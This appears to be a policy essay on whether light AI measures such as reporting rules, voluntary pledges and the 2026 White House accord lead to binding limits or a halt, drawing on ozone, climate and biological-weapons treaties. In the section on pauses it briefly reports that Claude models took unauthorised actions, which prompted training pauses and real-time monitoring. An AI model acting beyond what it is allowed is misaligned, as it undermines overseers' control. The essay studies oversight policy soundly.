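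The chemical industry shows how such a coalition can form. The main American chemical trade association helped negotiators work out inspection procedures for the Chemical Weapons Convention, then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. Its members did not want to make weapons, and they feared losing up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. AI companies differ because a halt would stop their main work. The closest equivalent to the threat of lost exports would be an agreement under which only participating countries could buy advanced chips.

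Companies can also resist preparatory measures because they look like a first step toward stricter rules. A rough calculation suggests that this fear has been important. BIS estimated that its reporting rule would take a developer 330 hours a year, which comes to $66,000 if staff time costs $200 an hour. The $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores would cover that for about 120 years. The RAISE Act requires more than the BIS rule and carries fines, but its direct costs can still hardly explain the spending. The donors more plausibly feared the laws that might follow, or wanted to warn other legislators.

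That fear has some basis. A former White House staff member argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that Trump's voluntary testing programme became a licensing system in practice within weeks of his signing it. The government cut off access to Fable 5 and then reportedly had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Nobody, including the government, seemed to know what a developer had to do to get permission. Officials had used export law against Fable 5, not the testing programme, but that would probably do little to reassure a company deciding whether to volunteer.

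Developers were still open to regulation. Anthropic asked for a clear legal process, and OpenAI asked for mandatory rules three months later. After an arbitrary order, companies can see a written law as protection. They will therefore resist a light measure less if it limits officials as well as companies. A reporting law could state which officials see the data, what they may use it for, and that a halt would need separate legal authority. Supporters of a halt would then have to pass another law or use an existing one to impose it, but companies would have less reason to fight the reporting requirement or hide information.

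Hiding a measure's possible use in a halt would be a mistake. If a government described a chip register purely as a measure against smuggling and then used it to enforce a halt, it would confirm the industry's suspicions and give companies reason to distrust every later request. The government could truthfully say that officials need the register for export controls now and might use it in an emergency.

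### The price of waiting

Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew from $15 billion in its 2023 financial year to $115 billion in 2025. Leading the Future's total spending on the midterms equals about four hours of those sales at the 2025 rate. Nvidia is not one of the network's main backers, but the comparison shows that the industry has so far spent little on politics relative to what it could afford. If Congress waits two years to act, it may face opponents with several times as much money.

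A halt itself would also cost a developer more if it came later. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and its revenue doubles annually. A six-month halt that froze revenue would leave it earning $10 billion a year instead of about $14 billion. The same halt two years later would leave it earning $40 billion a year instead of about $57 billion. That shortfall is about four times as large, so the developer would probably fight about four times as hard to avoid the halt.

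Data centres also cost money during a halt. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a cluster of 100,000 costs $3.1 billion. Spread over five years, that comes to about $155 million for every three months the chips sit idle, before rent and interest. An order that let companies use the chips to serve paying customers would avoid much of this loss, if there were enough customers. A developer that had borrowed on the promise of a better model would still have trouble repaying the loan.

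A halt will face more opponents once OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. Pension funds and ordinary savers will then own part of both companies. If a halt lowered the share prices, people who have never thought about AI policy would lose money, and they would quickly complain to politicians.

OpenAI became more willing to accept regulation between 2024 and 2026, while the industry was growing very fast. Writing a report takes about the same number of hours whether a developer earns $1 billion or $50 billion, so reports become easier to afford as developers grow. The cost of stopping, however, rises with revenue. Waiting may therefore make light measures easier to pass but a halt harder to order.

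A government could limit that problem while the sums are still smaller by requiring new loans and leases for large data centres to state who bears the loss if officials order a halt. Lenders would then price the risk in advance, and fewer companies could argue during an emergency that stopping would bankrupt them.

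## Do light measures lead to binding ones or take their place?

If light measures become easier to pass each year while a halt becomes harder to order, governments could end up with many reports and no power to stop AI development. That outcome depends on whether light measures make stricter ones more or less likely, and there are two opposing theories.

According to the stepping-stone theory, early rules lead an agency to hire staff, collect records and learn which definitions work, so lawmakers can extend an existing system in a crisis. According to the substitution theory, mild rules satisfy the public, so strict ones never follow. Companies that understand this will offer mild rules to prevent strict ones.

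### How a voluntary promise can prevent a law

The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, gave the substitution theory a mathematical form. In their model, people who want a law must spend time and money to get it, and companies can restrain themselves just enough to make the effort not worthwhile. Put simply, the public will campaign for a law only if

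L − V > K

where

- L is what a strict law would be worth to the public
- V is what the companies' voluntary measures are worth
- K is the cost of getting the law passed

Suppose, with invented figures, that L is 100 and K is 30. Companies can then prevent the law by offering measures worth 70. If K were 80, measures worth 20 would be enough. We would therefore expect companies to offer the most when the threat of a law is greatest. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat, and found that companies released less of the chemicals when membership rose.

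The public doesn't necessarily lose from this. In the first example, the companies' promise is worth 70 to the public, the same as a law worth 100 minus the 30 spent campaigning for it. But the calculation assumes that the promise will last. A company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and a promise to stop AI development becomes expensive exactly when a government might want a halt.

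The same inequality can describe the stepping-stone theory. A chip register run by a government agency raises V, so people may feel less need for anything stricter. But it may also lower K a great deal, because the agency already has the staff and data that the next law would require. An audit that a company arranges for itself also raises V, but leaves the government with little it could use later. By this reasoning, government-run measures are more likely than company-run ones to lead to stricter rules.

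Experimental evidence suggests that light measures can take the place of binding ones. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the American Political Science Review, describes experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The effect may wear off faster for AI, where one serious incident can make a voluntary promise look inadequate.

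Companies adopt some voluntary measures for non-political reasons. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon mentions the theory that pollution is a sign of inefficient production, so a company that pollutes less may also save money. AI companies similarly have their own reasons to keep agents from breaking into other people's computers.

### Ozone, climate and biological weapons

In March 1985 governments agreed in the Vienna Convention to study the ozone layer and exchange information about chemicals that might damage it, chiefly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The convention set no limits on these chemicals. In September 1987 the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century, and governments later agreed that these countries would phase out CFCs almost completely by 1996.

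The Vienna Convention, which led to the Montreal Protocol, is the best case for the theory that light measures lead to binding ones. The most useful part was a timetable: along with the convention, governments passed a resolution to resume talks on limiting CFCs and, if possible, to adopt a protocol in 1987. Formal reporting contributed little, because the convention did not take effect until September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the protocol, and nobody had yet filed a report under it.

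Other events helped bring about binding limits. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. A lawsuit had required the US Environmental Protection Agency to decide by late 1987 whether to restrict CFCs. American producers therefore expected limits at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and thought it could develop substitutes.

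The UN climate convention of 1992 required developed countries to report their greenhouse gas emissions and set a non-binding aim of returning those emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. It also required governments to review at their first conference whether this aim was adequate. By the time they met in Berlin in 1995, national reports showed that many countries would probably miss it. Governments concluded that the commitments were too weak and gave themselves until 1997 to agree on stronger ones. The result was the Kyoto Protocol, under which developed countries were to cut emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012.

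For climate change, the reports and the review date did lead to a binding rule, the Kyoto Protocol, but it achieved far less than the Montreal Protocol. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada later withdrew. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012. Fossil fuels supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy, and they were much harder to replace than DuPont's CFCs.

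The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, banned a class of weapons but included no system for checking compliance. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. For decades, fewer than half of the members submitted a report in a typical year. The Soviet Union submitted reports while hiding an enormous weapons programme.

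From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and could expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. The yearly reports clearly did not stop members from seeking something stronger, since they negotiated the protocol while the reports continued. But the reports could not overcome the main difficulties, because members decide by consensus and the same laboratory equipment can serve medicine or weapons.

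Three cases chosen for their different results can't show how often light measures lead to strict ones. They suggest that a timetable can produce a stricter agreement, but that whether it does depends heavily on how much compliance costs. A long halt would be closer to Kyoto than to Montreal in this respect, because frontier developers have no substitute for building better models.

### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

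Among AI companies, the longest test of both theories is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023. It set levels of dangerous capability and described safeguards for each. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not have the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It removed that pledge on 24 February 2026.

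Before then, the policy had partly served as a step toward binding law. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. But the American laws took up disclosure rather than the pause. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the framework need not include a promise to stop. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to such a promise, because signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

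The pledge was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do, but it will adopt the much stronger safeguards it recommends for the industry only if others do too or if it has a clear lead.

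Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds had not created the agreement about risk it had hoped for. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards when it was unsure, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking governments or other companies to act.

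A company that judges whether its own models have crossed a threshold also has a reason not to find that they have. Under the old policy, such a finding could have forced Anthropic to introduce very costly safeguards or pause. Williams and Freund therefore think that honesty about these limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They acknowledge a drawback, because an actual pause would have credibly signalled danger and might have prompted other developers or governments to act. The new policy instead has public safety goals, which Anthropic does not treat as firm commitments, and reports on overall risk every three to six months, which it largely writes and judges itself.

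In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticised the change, writing that Anthropic was abandoning its experiment in voluntary self-government. A commenter on the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that such policies had always depended on turning into regulation, which had become "extremely unlikely". Three American states have now made disclosure compulsory, so the commenter was too pessimistic about disclosure but remains right about the pause.

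Anthropic dropped the pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, so a mild law may have displaced a stricter promise. The timing fits the R Street Institute's warning about a false baseline of safety. However, Anthropic complained that governments had done too little, and did not say that the law had made its promise unnecessary.

### Pauses without a pledge

Anthropic still paused some of its training within six months of dropping its pledge. Its models had taken unauthorised actions, and it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which it trains and tests them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's wider pause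 in September and Anthropic's six-week delay in November followed the same pattern.

Incidents seem to have done more than written promises to prompt pauses. Anthropic paused only after it no longer had a policy saying it might. The pauses gave engineers some practice at stopping and restarting work, but a government could not have extended them beyond what the developers wanted.

These pauses did not reduce demand for binding rules, contrary to what the substitution theory would predict. Both companies kept asking for common rules, partly to stop rivals from gaining on a company that pauses. An agreement that includes every major company removes that motive, which may help explain why voluntary programmes discouraged stricter rules most when a whole industry joined.

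### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 is much closer to an industry-wide programme. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company should monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The government does not appoint the auditors, who have no common testing method.

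Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had previously promised them. The accord leaves open the possibility of later legislation but sets no date for deciding on it: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

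On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed that each company would have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These new deadlines make it easier for outsiders to see whether a company has kept its word, but a company that misses one will not have broken any law.

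In an earlier White House deal, in July 2023, seven companies promised President Biden that they would test their products for security risks and help people recognise AI-generated material. Experts said the companies already did most of this, according to The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023). Three months later Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made reports on training compulsory. But he had announced further executive action on the day of the deal, so he probably would have issued some order anyway. Trump, by contrast, promised on the day he signed his accord that he would never "stifle" AI.

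There is little sign so far that the accord has replaced legislation, mainly because opponents of legislation were already blocking bills. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, WLRN reported. On the day of the accord, he offered "steady hands" but did not propose a bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

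Two weeks before the accord, the Senate had also blocked a bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, that would have required every advanced model to have a kill switch operated by its developer. Kennedy used a procedure that fails if one senator objects, and Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul offered a committee to study the dangers instead, and that Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay. Paul was openly proposing a study, which is about the lightest measure there is, in place of a binding rule.

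Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had a similar concern about reports. He declined to back a bipartisan bill as a first step because much of it concerned disclosure after an incident, according to Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. His concern is fair if reports are all that Congress will pass, but holding out for more can mean getting nothing. A Republican objection blocked Warner's own AI safety bill soon afterwards (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

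The accord may have more influence in 2027, when companies can point to their new auditors and ask Congress to wait for results. That request will be more persuasive than asking Congress to trust a promise. Lawmakers could respond by requesting the auditors' findings and using them to draft a law.

### How to design a measure that can lead to the next one

Legislators can decide whether a light measure includes a route to a stricter one, though they have little control over when the next incident happens. The table compares four American examples.

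| Measure | Scheduled review | Trigger for stronger action | Legal basis | Limit on stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic revises it when it chooses | Capability levels that Anthropic judges | None | None |
| White House accord | Deadlines for company controls, but none for legislation | None | None | None |
| California SB 53 | State officials recommend updated definitions every year from 2027 | None; an incident leads only to a report | State law | Cities and counties cannot add their own rules on catastrophic risk |
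| FRONTIER Act as introduced (bill) | Officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Federal law, if passed | States could not add new duties in several areas |

A measure with a review date also needs a rule for what happens if governments disagree at the review. The Montreal Protocol requires governments to reassess its limits at least every four years. A large majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the change applies to all members without a new treaty. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also meet regularly to review it, but any one of them can block a change.

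Congress has avoided such deadlocks before. Between 1988 and 2005, it let independent commissions draw up lists of military bases to close. Once the executive branch had approved a list, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the entire list, which it never did. A similar law could let an expert panel lower a compute threshold unless Congress objected within 45 days, so that members would no longer have to vote for each unpopular change.

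Anthropic's experience shows how a trigger written in advance can fail. The company had to judge an uncertain capability, and a finding against itself would have been expensive. A law could instead use a concrete event, such as an AI agent breaking into another organisation's systems, and have someone the developer does not pay judge whether the trigger has been met. It could also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. For example, the stricter safeguards could apply until the developer shows they are unnecessary.

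A statute is harder to undo than a promise or an executive action. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times between April and July. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order by himself, and his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule before it took effect. The president would usually need both houses of Congress to remove a duty from federal law. A statute can also create an office with a budget, whose staff could prepare the next rule.

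A light federal law should also leave states free to adopt stricter rules. The Montreal Protocol lets each country set stricter limits than the agreed ones, so one government can act first and show the others that the cost is bearable. American states have played a similar role in AI policy, with New York and Illinois following California, and a federal ban on stricter state rules would end that.

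These features would add to companies' fear that a light measure is only a first step. Legislators can reduce that fear by writing the law so that it automatically triggers a vote on stronger measures rather than the measures themselves. For example, the law could require an outside investigation within 30 days of a serious incident and a vote in Congress on a prepared bill within 60. Developers would know that no official could use the reporting law to stop them, and supporters of a halt would be sure of a vote while people still remembered the incident.
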